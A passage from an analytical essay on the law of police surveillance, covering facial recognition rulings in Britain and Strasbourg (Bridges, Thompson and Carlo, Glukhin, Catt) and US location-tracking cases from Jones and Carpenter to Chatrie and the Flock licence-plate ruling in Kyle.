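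Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The Met reviewed its rules and published a new policy in September 2024. It agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and he and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

Under that policy, the Met may use live facial recognition in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect public events and critical infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The dispute was about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. It can treat one as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police area.

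The claimants argued that officers could still choose almost any busy place. Professor Martin Utley, who did their modelling, estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 85% of the Met's territory, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The Met estimated that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the parts where it could place a camera covered 7.6%.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports because they thought the size of the area does not determine whether a policy counts as law. They asked whether the policy gave officers so much discretion that its scope depended on their will, and found it did not. An authorising officer must approve each deployment and judge whether it is proportionate, with guidance about sensitive places such as clinics, schools and places of worship. Police may put someone suspected of a lesser crime on a hotspot's watchlist only if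 they associate that type of offence with the hotspot. The judges accepted that some people on the watchlist have no such link to the hotspot, including suspects in serious crimes and anyone the courts want. The claimants had objected to the phrase "operational experience", one of the grounds on which the Met can identify a hotspot. The judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

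These rules are much clearer than those in South Wales, and the claimants named no specific safeguard that was missing. It is less clear how much the rules restrict the police in practice, because the permitted types of offence include theft, drugs and violence, which must be common in many hotspots.

The system's overtness also helped the Met. In considering how precise the policy had to be, the judges noted that the system "does not involve covert surveillance" and is used to find people already on a list. They concluded that Londoners could foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of travelling through an area where police were using it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, urged the judges to reconsider how intrusive the technology is. They were not persuaded that the technology or any other material factor had changed significantly since *Bridges*,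 although the scale of its use had changed a good deal.

| | South Wales, 2017 and 2018 | London, September 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 50 | 130 |
| Faces processed | about 500,000 | 1,707,194 |
| Faces per deployment | about 10,000 | about 13,100 |
| Names on a watchlist | 400 to 800 | 13,419 to 19,199 |
| Comparisons per deployment | about 6 million | about 200 million |

The last row multiplies the number of faces by the length of a typical watchlist. The software in London made over 30 times as many comparisons per deployment as in South Wales, mainly because the lists were about 25 times longer. In the laboratory's tests, a list ten times longer made a false match about ten times more likely, but someone walking past would have no way of knowing how long the list was.

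The ruling left a lot undecided because the claimants challenged only the clarity of the policy, not its proportionality. The judges therefore did not have to decide how to weigh a small effect on more than a million people in a challenge to a general policy. Holgate and Farbey did repeat the earlier point that a negligible effect does not become weightier because many people experience it. There were signs in the Met's records that it had used the same watchlist in different places, but the judges treated this as a question about practice and reached no conclusion. They also heard little about whether the cameras are used more often in areas where ethnic minorities live. William Page, a legal scholar writing on the media law blog Inforrm, calls this a missed opportunity and concludes that the legality of the policy "rests on an incomplete legal analysis". He reports that Thompson intends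 to appeal.

### Signs, announcements and permanent cameras

Under its rules, the Met should announce deployments beforehand on its website and social media, except in urgent cases or where an announcement could compromise intelligence or the operation. At the site, officers must use marked vehicles or boards, put signs or an equivalent warning outside the area where the cameras can recognise faces, and be able to answer questions. The exceptions cover only the advance announcement, so even an unannounced deployment should be visible on the day. South Wales Police advertised deployments on Facebook and Twitter, put large notices on its vans and about 100 metres from the cameras, and handed out cards.

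Some people still do not see the notices. Bridges said he was within about ten feet of the van in the shopping street without seeing a sign. The Court of Appeal accepted that a large number of people probably did not know the software was processing their faces, but still regarded the deployments as overt. This fits the British definition, which depends on what the watchers do to hide the surveillance. Carlo complained that the Met's signs were inadequate and its social media posts did not make clear where the cameras would be. Holgate and Farbey set this aside as a complaint about how officers apply the policy, so their ruling does not settle whether the notices work.

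Notice can also lead people to stay away. Carlo decided not to attend a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced that it would use live facial recognition there, and she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The announcement let her avoid the cameras, but only by giving up a protest. Hidden cameras would not have kept her away, because she would not have known about them. Good notice can therefore discourage people from demonstrating more than secrecy would.

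Some people cover their faces instead. Carlo said she had seen officers stop people for this, and that one officer called it suspicious while accepting that it was legal. This is one witness's account, and the judges did not admit the statement containing it because it concerned officers' conduct.

Notice is likely to be less useful with permanent cameras, like those in part of Croydon in south London. If police announce that a van will come for a day, people can put off a shopping trip, but those who live or work beside a permanent camera cannot avoid it every day. If police can turn recognition on and off in a camera that otherwise only records, passers-by cannot tell by looking whether recognition is on.

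Holgate and Farbey thought it would be speculation to consider permanent cameras or links to ordinary CCTV. The Court of Appeal had likewise refused to consider what would happen if police connected the country's CCTV to facial recognition software and tracked people from place to place. The two rulings therefore apply to temporary deployments, but Inforrm reports that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of the technology, expects live facial recognition to spread to fixed cameras.

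### Does instant deletion make the intrusion slight?

The strongest police argument is that when a face produces no match, the software deletes its template almost immediately and no officer sees it. This is largely why the Court of Appeal found the effect on Bridges negligible. It called automatic deletion "crucial" and wanted the rules to require it, because the South Wales documents only described it. Holgate and Farbey added that, errors aside, the Met has no interest in the passers-by whose faces it processes.

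The argument is persuasive about storage. The police cannot look up where someone was last month from a template they no longer have, and they cannot combine a year of such sightings into a picture of that person's life. Nor does an unmatched template become a lasting record like the ones in *Rotaru* and *P.G. and J.H.*

Police keep the camera footage longer than the face templates. South Wales Police kept its feed for 31 days, during which software could in principle have made new templates from it. The Met also keeps footage for up to 31 days, though its system blurs unmatched faces for anyone viewing it.

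Critics reply that deletion comes too late, because the software has already checked the person against the list. The Equality and Human Rights Commission called this mass surveillance. An officer at a station entrance who compared every passenger's identity card with a list of wanted people would still have checked every passenger, even if the officer wrote nothing down. The comparison is imperfect because the officer would stop the passengers and learn their names, while the software neither delays nor identifies people it does not match. One such check can reasonably be considered trivial, but it is less clear that 1.7 million of them are.

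Deletion does not help people whom the software matches wrongly. The Met's system produced 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and officers engaged with the person in eight cases. That is a small number for a system that processes so many faces, but people matched wrongly may have to prove who they are, as Thompson did. Deletion can also make it harder to prove that a scan took place. South Wales Police could not check whether its system had processed Bridges's face, and for practical reasons it accepted his account.

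The biggest problem is that people in the street cannot tell whether the police delete their facial templates. If a force started keeping them, it would gain a searchable record of who had passed each camera and when, while the van and the sign could look the same. The protection depends on a rule requiring deletion and on someone checking that the police obey it, and using the cameras openly does not ensure either.

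### The Home Office's proposals

The Home Office ran its consultation from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, before the High Court ruled in *Thompson and Carlo*. The Home Office thought the police already had a legal basis for facial recognition but that the law was too complicated. Someone in Croydon who wanted to understand the use of live facial recognition on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national police guidance document, and the local force's policy and assessments.

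The new framework would set rules for overt use only. The Home Office left covert use out of the consultation because RIPA and other strict laws already apply to it. But the Home Office also listed nine factors for judging how far a use of biometric data interferes with privacy, and one was whether police acquire, retain and search the data "overtly or covertly". The others include the seriousness of the harm police want to prevent, the number of people affected, who can see the results, and whether officials originally collected the data for another purpose, such as issuing passports.

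The proposals use the overt/covert distinction in two ways. It decides which law applies, and it is also one of several considerations within the new law. As a consideration, it covers acquiring, retaining and searching the data. On that wording, if police acquired an image of a face openly but searched for it secretly, the secrecy of the search would count.

The Home Office consultation also covers searches of recorded footage, which the people filmed cannot see happening. One of its examples resembles the case of the officer with three weeks of high-street recordings. In it, police use software to search hundreds of hours of high-street CCTV for a man wanted for a violent offence, and work out his route from the style and colour of his jacket. The Home Office asked whether the new rules should cover this kind of object recognition.

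The authorisation requirements for live facial recognition and directed surveillance are already more alike than their separate legal categories suggest. National police guidance requires written approval for live facial recognition from a superintendent or above, or from an inspector in an emergency. A superintendent can also authorise directed surveillance, but under rules made by Parliament, whereas the police can change their own guidance. The consultation asked whether some uses of biometric technology should need permission from an independent body, which would go further than the law on directed surveillance.

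The public seems to find live facial recognition less acceptable than retrospective searches, which are less visible. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, 81% thought it always or usually acceptable for police to use facial recognition on images after an event, compared with 59% for live facial recognition against crime. The survey had no question about secrecy, and people may prefer retrospective searches because they begin with an actual crime and do not involve scanning a crowd. Still, the answers give little support to the idea that people mind surveillance less when they can see it.

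The government replied on 4 November 2026 with the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The same day, ministers promised tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The legislation would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses.

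The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supported the plan but wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards. Civil liberties groups called the police's use of the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Until Parliament passes new legislation, the police will mostly set their own detailed rules on who can go on a watchlist and where the cameras can go.

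## Searching recorded footage of public protest

In retrospective facial recognition, unlike the live kind, police take a face from an existing recording or photograph and compare it with a database, perhaps days or years after the event. Political protest is a hard case because protesters want people to see them, often film themselves, and can be filmed without hidden cameras, but most take part as anonymous members of a crowd. Software can now identify them by name.

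### Glukhin and the cardboard figure

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a protest on the Moscow metro. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom police had arrested eleven days earlier for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Photographs and a video of Glukhin appeared on a public channel on the messaging service Telegram.

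The metro police's anti-extremism unit reported the images the next day, after monitoring the internet. The images did not include his name, but by 26 August the unit had identified him and found his address. In its report, the unit attributed this to "operational-search activities" but did not explain what they were. On 30 August officers went to his home, did not find him there, and arrested him about an hour later at a metro station. He said they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

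A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. Russian law allowed one person to demonstrate without notice unless he used a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one because it had a prop. To build the case, police had collected recordings from three stations. At one of them they asked for twenty minutes from each of 22 cameras, more than seven hours of footage in total.

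Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges in Strasbourg accepted on circumstantial evidence that they had. The police had identified an anonymous man in less than two days and never said how. The Russian government did not comment on the allegation, even though the Court had asked about it specifically. It also relied on a decree requiring metro cameras that could identify "target persons", which the judges read as an implicit admission. They also noted a report on arrests after protests by OVD-Info, an independent Russian human rights project, which had found that the police never admitted in their files to using the technology in such cases. The inference depended heavily on the government's silence, and a firm denial might have defeated it.

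The Court had long held, in *Rotaru* and other cases, that officials can interfere with private life by keeping files on someone's public activities. It found that the police had interfered with Glukhin's private life both when they identified him from the Telegram images and when they located him on the metro. In support, it cited 2021 Council of Europe guidelines, under which police may not run facial recognition on online pictures or camera footage on the sole ground that the people in them made the images available.

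The Court did not rule on whether the law was foreseeable. The Russian statute on operational searches covered only crimes, so it could not justify the police's actions against Glukhin, whose offence was administrative. Other laws let officers gather evidence of minor offences and gave them access to the metro cameras, and the judges accepted these as a legal basis. But they had "strong doubts" that the rules were good enough. One provision allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court case. The rules did not limit when or why police could process such data, or whom they could target, and the government pointed to no authorisation procedure, supervision or remedy.

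The judges decided the case on whether the measures were necessary. They considered them particularly intrusive and required a high level of justification, and the highest level for live facial recognition. The images also revealed a political opinion, which European law protects more strongly than ordinary personal data. The man had protested alone and peacefully, blocking no one and damaging nothing. The Court found no "pressing social need" for facial recognition and held unanimously that Russia had violated Article 8. It also found that the arrest and conviction violated his freedom of expression, because the Russian courts had given no reason for them beyond the need to punish a breach of the rules. It awarded him €9,800 in damages, though Russia had by then left the Convention.

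The Court did not ask whether the surveillance was overt or covert. The mayor's official website had reported on Moscow's cameras in 2017, and the Telegram channel was public, so only the search was secret. That secrecy mattered when the judges had to establish what had happened, and it had some bearing on their doubts about safeguards, but they would presumably have found the same violation if the police had told Glukhin exactly how they found him.

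In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights declined to say whether police may use facial recognition in general, and accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern identification techniques. A person who commits a serious assault at a demonstration would have a much weaker case than Glukhin's.

### Catt and the notes on his protests

Police can also breach Article 8 with notes written without software. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) concerned John Catt of Brighton, born in 1925 and active in the peace movement since 1948. From 2005 he joined demonstrations by Smash EDO, a group that wanted to close a local arms components factory. Some of its protests involved serious disorder, so many police attended. Officers arrested Catt twice for obstructing the highway, but he was never convicted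 of any offence.

In 2010 he asked the police what they held on him. They disclosed 66 entries from a database known as the "Extremism database". All of them were in records about other people or events that mentioned him in passing. Most gave his name, date of birth, address and the fact that he was there. Thirteen concerned events outside the Smash EDO campaign, including a trade union conference and a demonstration about Gaza. He asked the police to delete the entries, and they refused without giving reasons.

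British judges disagreed about how much this mattered. The High Court thought Article 8 did not apply at all. The Court of Appeal found that the police had not shown the information was of any use to them. The Supreme Court then ruled for the police by four to one. Lord Sumption, for the majority, thought the intrusion minor, since the primary facts were in the public domain and Catt had gone to these events to draw attention to a cause. Lady Hale agreed with the result but said she would have been inclined to decide otherwise if the police had gathered everything they had on Catt into a single record. That distinction makes little difference in a searchable database, where anyone who searches for his name gets something close to a single record.

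The European Court of Human Rights considered collection and retention separately. It accepted that officers needed to collect the information, because police must gather intelligence before they can judge its value and because Catt had publicly aligned himself with a violent protest group. In discussing collection, it also noted that the police had obtained the data overtly. But it found no pressing need to retain the data. The rules set no maximum retention period, only a minimum of six years before a review, and it was unclear whether anyone had carried out the reviews in a meaningful way. The police had concluded that Catt was not a danger to anyone but still kept records of his political activity.

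His right to ask for the records had not helped much either. After the Supreme Court's judgment, the government found four more records mentioning him and could not explain why the police had not disclosed them earlier.

So openness counted in favour of the police when they collected the information, but did little for them afterwards. The judges even took guidance from cases about covert surveillance on the need for care with obscure powers and improving technology. Judge Koskelo, joined by Judge Felici, went further in a separate opinion. She accepted that secret surveillance calls for stricter law, but thought that neither overt collection nor the public nature of the facts made a decisive difference to the protection people need. She would have found the rules too vague to count as law.

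| Stage | *Catt* (2019) | *Glukhin* (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Officers' notes on his attendance: justified | Public images and metro footage: no separate ruling |
| Storage | Notes kept with no maximum period: unlawful | Screenshots kept in a case file: no separate ruling |
| Analysis | Not in dispute | Facial recognition to name and find him: unlawful |
| Use | Internal police use: no separate ruling | Arrest and fine: breach of freedom of expression |

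The UK responded to *Catt* mainly by changing how police manage their records. According to the UK Government's *Action Report Catt v the United Kingdom* (2025), the unit that held the database no longer exists and a new national database has replaced the old one. The police had deleted the remaining references to Catt by October 2019, except in a restricted copy that they must preserve for a public inquiry into undercover policing. Officers in England and Wales now record political opinions only if these are relevant to the threat or risk a person poses. They review records in the least serious category after six clear years, but each new entry restarts that period. If police noted the same campaigner at a demonstration every year, the scheduled review might never happen, although the campaigner could still ask for deletion.

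### A search that no sign can announce

Police had entries on Catt because officers were present, knew or learned who he was, and wrote it down. Protesters whom nobody recognised did not appear in the notes. With facial recognition, police no longer need an officer to recognise someone who was caught on camera. The software also works on recordings made before it existed, so a council's camera sign from 2010 could not have warned marchers about these searches, which were not yet possible.

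Police can start with an unknown face in a recording and search a database for a name, which is how Britain's national tool works. They can also start with a known person and search archived footage to reconstruct where he went, as in the Home Office's example of the man traced by his jacket through hundreds of hours of CCTV.

The jacket search may be the more troubling of the two for protesters. In *Glukhin* the judges put great weight on the biometric data that the police had extracted from his face. A jacket is not biometric data, so police could search for one to trace a marcher's route home without triggering the rules that protect facial data. Covering the face would not prevent this. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, wrote in its reply to the Home Office consultation that gait recognition, which identifies people by their walk, also works on masked people, and at a greater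 range than facial recognition.

Silkie Carlo could avoid the Met's vans by staying away from the Coronation protest, but someone who has already marched no longer has that option, and the risk lasts as long as the footage does. OVD-Info described Russian protesters waiting a long time to find out whether police would come for them, and some were charged more than six months after the event.

The European Court of Human Rights treats live facial recognition as more intrusive than retrospective searches, and the British public seems to agree. Live use is more worrying because of its scale and immediacy, but retrospective searches plainly give people less notice.

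### How often British police search

British police run over 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office, and some forces also have local systems. Liberty reports that national searches almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. The UK Government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* puts the number of searchable pictures at about 19 million, all taken when police detained someone. If every search covers the whole collection, the software makes about 475 billion comparisons a month. The Met's live cameras made roughly 26 billion comparisons between September 2024 and May 2025.

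Most of the people whose pictures are searched were nowhere near the crime. They are in the database because police once arrested them, and Liberty says it includes millions of unlawfully stored images of people never charged with an offence. None of them learns that a search included their picture unless it leads police to them.

A larger database produces more false matches, as a longer watchlist does. At the error rate per comparison that laboratory tests found for the Met's live software, each search of 19 million pictures would produce about 0.3 false matches on average, which adds up to some 8,000 a month nationally. This is only a rough guide, because the national tool uses different software and often searches with poor images, and trained operators review the results.

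The errors fall unevenly. In December 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office acknowledged "historical bias" in the national algorithm in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, so the people in the pictures had little chance of finding out how the searches performed. Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, reports that tests found more false positives for Black and Asian faces, and that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

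### Murray's case for new tests

Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, thinks existing law has not caught up with retrospective facial recognition. In *Police Use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology*, Murray (2023) calls the technology a step change in what police can do and says it has received surprisingly little attention.

He challenges the assumption that the common law and police forces' own policies can together satisfy the requirement that an interference be "in accordance with the law". Many of those policies were hard to read. In 2023 he complained that forces were failing to publish when and how they used retrospective searches, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. He also questions whether the necessity test is adequate as courts now apply it. Because courts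 weigh a measure's benefit against its harm, he wants a clearer account of how police should present evidence for a search and how to identify the harm it does.

The harm he has most in mind is the chilling effect, where people change lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of being watched. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, interviewed 44 people about this effect, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. They were opposition politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and civil society leaders who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it.

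The interviewees overwhelmingly said that they censored themselves, that people avoided individuals and organisations they thought the state was watching, and that trust within groups broke down, which made it harder to organise. Some interviewees found that others were avoiding them. The accounts from the two countries were very similar.

Murray and colleagues use this to explain why courts may strike the wrong balance. Police and intelligence agencies can point to successful operations, but nobody can produce evidence of a meeting that never took place. If courts accepted every claim of deterrence, they would accept false ones too. Courts also tend to examine one right at a time, so they may miss combined damage to privacy, speech and assembly.

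The interviews are at best suggestive evidence about British street footage. The researchers chose people who already believed the state was watching them, in countries known for repressing opponents. The surveillance also combined physical and digital methods, so the interviews do not isolate the effect of a face search. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of the effect is uncertain and expect it to vary from place to place. They reply that similar research in Britain and the United States supports the same conclusion, and that fear of the state matters more than the particular technique. That is plausible for activists who expect trouble from the police, but it is harder to believe that a family on a large, lawful march in London would behave like an opposition organiser in Harare.

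In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights held that using facial recognition on peaceful protesters could deter expression and assembly, and in *Catt* it held that keeping records of protesters "must have had" such an effect. It did not rely on a count of people who had stayed away to reach either conclusion.

Police searches of protest footage can deter people from marching even if each search stays secret. People only need to know that police can search the footage by face, because anyone who marches then has to consider that they might be identified.

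### The police case

Police can answer that most retrospective searches are very different from the one in *Glukhin*. After a crime, officers compare a face recorded on camera with pictures of people already arrested, without scanning a crowd or stopping passers-by. They have done much the same with fingerprints for over a century, and few people object to an officer identifying a burglar that way. The alternative might be to publish the suspect's picture and ask the public for a name, which would expose him to far more people than a database search does.

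After the riots in the summer of 2024, retrospective searches led to 127 arrests, according to the Home Office. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the police inspectorate wants forces to "fully exploit" the tool and to check images against the databases before closing any investigation. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University who replied to the Home Office consultation, opposes bans and moratoriums, including one that Fussey and Murray proposed, and favours requiring higher levels of authorisation as the stakes rise.

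This is a strong defence of the typical search, but the features that make that search acceptable are largely matters of practice. Parliament has set detailed rules on how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints, depending partly on the offence. The Home Office admits that the rules on facial images leave more room for discretion and have no specific statutory oversight. If officers ran every face in a recording of a march through the database, they would be using the same tool as in a burglary case, and the marchers would know no more about the search than a burglary suspect does.

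The search sometimes extends beyond people whom police have arrested. Home Office staff can search passport and immigration photographs for the police, but published conditions limit this to serious crime, national security and the protection of life. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, it emerged in 2024 that forces had used the passport database, which holds pictures of over 45 million people.

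The Home Office has suggested that a violent assault or significant criminal damage at a protest might be serious enough to justify searching the footage. The UN human rights chief took a similar position in a 2020 report, set out in *Glukhin*, which would allow police to use existing recordings only to identify people suspected of serious crimes. Such a rule would let police pursue the rioters of 2024 and would have protected Glukhin. But the consultation also raised the possibility of using facial recognition and similar technologies before a protest, when there may be no crime to investigate and no image to start from, to keep the event safe for the majority.

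## Licence-plate cameras in the United States

Licence-plate readers photograph each passing vehicle, read its plate and store it with the place and time. An officer can later enter a plate and get a list of where the cameras recorded the car, whereas a British officer who wants to know where a man went last week has to find him in the footage first. The cameras are in plain view beside American roads, but judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search the records.

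### How the Flock network works

Flock Safety is the best-known supplier. Police put its cameras, which usually have a solar panel on top, on utility poles, traffic lights and patrol cars. Neighbourhood groups also buy them. In *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), a lecture published by Stanford Law School, the Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr explained that several companies sell similar readers, and that Flock got ahead with sharper pictures and lower prices. Kerr also said the cameras look unremarkable. A driver who notices one cannot tell how many others it is linked to, or who can search their records.

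Flock's software reads the plate and also describes the vehicle. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a federal lawsuit, lists the ways an officer can search. These are by full or partial plate, by "Vehicle Fingerprint" (Flock's name for features such as make, colour and roof racks), by typing a description, or by uploading a picture. An officer can therefore search for a grey saloon with a dented door without knowing its plate. The plaintiffs have an interest in making the cameras sound powerful, but Flock advertises the same features to its customers.

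How far back an officer can search depends on how long the system keeps its records. Flock usually keeps them for 30 days, but customers or state laws can change that. Virginia has limited police to 21 days since July 2025. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a plate they are looking for.

Police forces can also share access to their cameras. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, recounts how authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras in 2025 for a woman who they said had carried out her own abortion. Some of the cameras were in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his office was trying to get her to a hospital. Even on his account, Illinois residents who had followed their own council's debate about cameras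 would have had little reason to expect a Texas sheriff to search the footage.

### Jones, Carpenter and the mosaic theory

The law on these searches comes from cases about other devices. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the GPS case that prompted the cost estimates by Bankston and Soltani, police had a warrant to put a tracker on a suspect's car, but they fitted it a day after the warrant expired and outside the jurisdiction it covered. The majority relied on the fact that police attached the device, so its reasoning does not help a driver whose car nobody has touched.

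The appeals court that heard the case before the Supreme Court had given a different reason, which lawyers now call the mosaic theory. It reasoned that a stranger may see any one of a man's journeys, but the chance that anyone would see all of them over a month is practically nil, so he has not exposed the whole to the public. The court was directly answering the hypothetical police car in *Knotts*.

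Five Justices in *Jones* were drawn to some version of this idea. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, accepted short-term tracking on public streets but thought that longer tracking violates a reasonable expectation of privacy in investigations of most offences. He did not say how long was too long, only that the police had surely passed that point before four weeks. Justice Sotomayor was more worried about what a record of someone's journeys would reveal, such as visits to a psychiatrist, a union meeting or a mosque. She also thought that GPS tracking escapes the ordinary checks on police, "limited police resources and community hostility", because it is cheap and secret. Secrecy weakens the check of community hostility because people cannot object to tracking they do not know about. This point is close to the accountability argument for strict rules on covert surveillance, and it is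 rare in American cases on searches.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) turned much of this into law. Police investigating a string of shop robberies got 127 days of a suspect's location records from his mobile phone company without a warrant, a total of 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others, such as a bank or a phone company.

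The Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people do not give up all Fourth Amendment protection by going out in public. He called the records "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled", and was troubled that they let police trace a person's past movements. An officer tailing a car has to choose whom to follow beforehand, but police with stored phone records can choose a person today and see where he went last month. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records is a search, and did not decide whether the same is true for shorter periods.

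Roberts also wrote that the Court was not calling into question conventional tools such as security cameras. Much of the dispute about licence-plate readers since then has been over whether a network of them is more like a security camera or a phone company's records.

### Baltimore's announced flights

Unlike these cases, the Baltimore case involved surveillance that the police had told people about. In 2016 the city's police secretly tested aircraft that photographed most of the city from above, and the tests caused an outcry when journalists found out about them. In 2020 the police tried again openly. The commissioner announced a six-month trial, officials held public meetings about it, and the city's spending board approved the contract.

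The aircraft flew in daylight for up to twelve hours a day and photographed about 90% of the city every second. People appeared as single dots. When someone reported a serious crime, analysts could follow the dots near the scene backwards and forwards in time and check them against street cameras and licence-plate readers. The contractor kept the pictures for 45 days.

A community group called Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle sued. A trial judge and a three-judge appeal panel sided with the police. In June 2021, however, the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states, reversed by eight votes to seven. The majority held that "accessing its data is a search" because the programme let police learn things from the whole of a person's movements.

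The police had argued that each dot was anonymous and that their analysts lost track of it overnight. The majority answered that the phone records in *Carpenter* had gaps too, and that police could identify the person behind a dot from where it started and ended each day, with help from cameras on the ground. In dissent, Judge Wilkinson stressed Baltimore's many murders and thought the city should be free to try to prevent them.

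Baltimore is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this area of law, because police there flew much the same system first secretly and then openly. Publicity helped by letting residents debate the open flights before they began. The flights had ended and the city had cancelled the contract by the time of the ruling. But publicity did not affect whether there was a search. The majority also said the search happens when police look at the stored pictures, a stage residents could not watch.

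### Chatrie and two hours of location data

The Supreme Court's most recent ruling, *Chatrie v. United States*, came on 29 June 2026. A robber had held up a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, and police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Over several rounds, Google gave them increasingly detailed data on fewer users, until they had three names and about two hours of data on Okello Chatrie.

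NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search when they used a geofence warrant. Justice Kagan wrote for five Justices that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as well to Google's records, which located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes.

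The government mainly argued that two hours is much less than 127 days. Kagan replied that two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". She saw no precedent for applying it only once police have gone too far. Her reasoning differs considerably from Alito's in *Jones*, which depended entirely on how long the tracking lasted.

The government also pointed out that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History feature. The majority was not persuaded, partly because Google's request for his permission had not described how much the feature would collect. Drivers get even less notice of licence-plate cameras, because nobody asks their permission and they see, at most, a camera on a pole.

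Chatrie will probably not benefit from the ruling, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one. Justice Alito argued in dissent that the majority's opinion was therefore advisory. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have argued there that it was too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

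One of the six votes may not carry over to licence plates. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result because he regarded the location records as Chatrie's own "papers and effects", a kind of electronic diary that Google held for him. A photograph of a car, taken by a camera that the police pay for, hardly seems to be the driver's property. The five justices who signed Kagan's opinion would still be a majority if they treated the cameras like phones.

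### The deputy and the California plate

*United States v. Kyle* is the first prominent case in which a federal judge has thought so. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, came across a car with California plates and searched Flock's national database for it. The search returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, searched the database again, questioned her about where she had been, and then searched the car, where he found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

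Accounts differ on whether Alaniz saw a traffic violation before he first searched the system. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he saw the car change lanes without signalling. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that he had not yet seen any violation when he first searched, although he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. Judge Sara Hill wrote that the California plate was his only apparent reason for searching.

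On 1 October 2026 Hill ruled that querying the database was a Fourth Amendment search and that Alaniz had needed a warrant. Alaniz had decided to search the car mainly because of what he found in the database, so Hill excluded the drugs from evidence as well.

Hill answered the objection that anybody could have seen Kyle's car on the road by pointing out that mobile phones "also move in public places where people can see you in plain view", and the Supreme Court had protected their records anyway. She accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone does. But the system records everyone and, in her words, "serves up the information to law enforcement on demand". She was troubled that police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog" where people go over a long period, and later use the result for any purpose when it suits them.

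She called this "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice", echoing the Supreme Court's phrase in *Knotts* for a practice it had put off considering. Hill thought the time to consider it had more or less come.

The judge objected to both collecting and searching the data, although she forbade neither. Under her ruling, police in Oklahoma may keep their cameras and need a warrant only for some searches. Whether Kyle knew about the cameras did not affect the outcome. Kyle presumably learned of the database search when a deputy at the roadside began asking about her travels. Most people never find out about such searches, and she probably would not have either if he had let her drive on.

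### Norfolk, San Jose and Alabama

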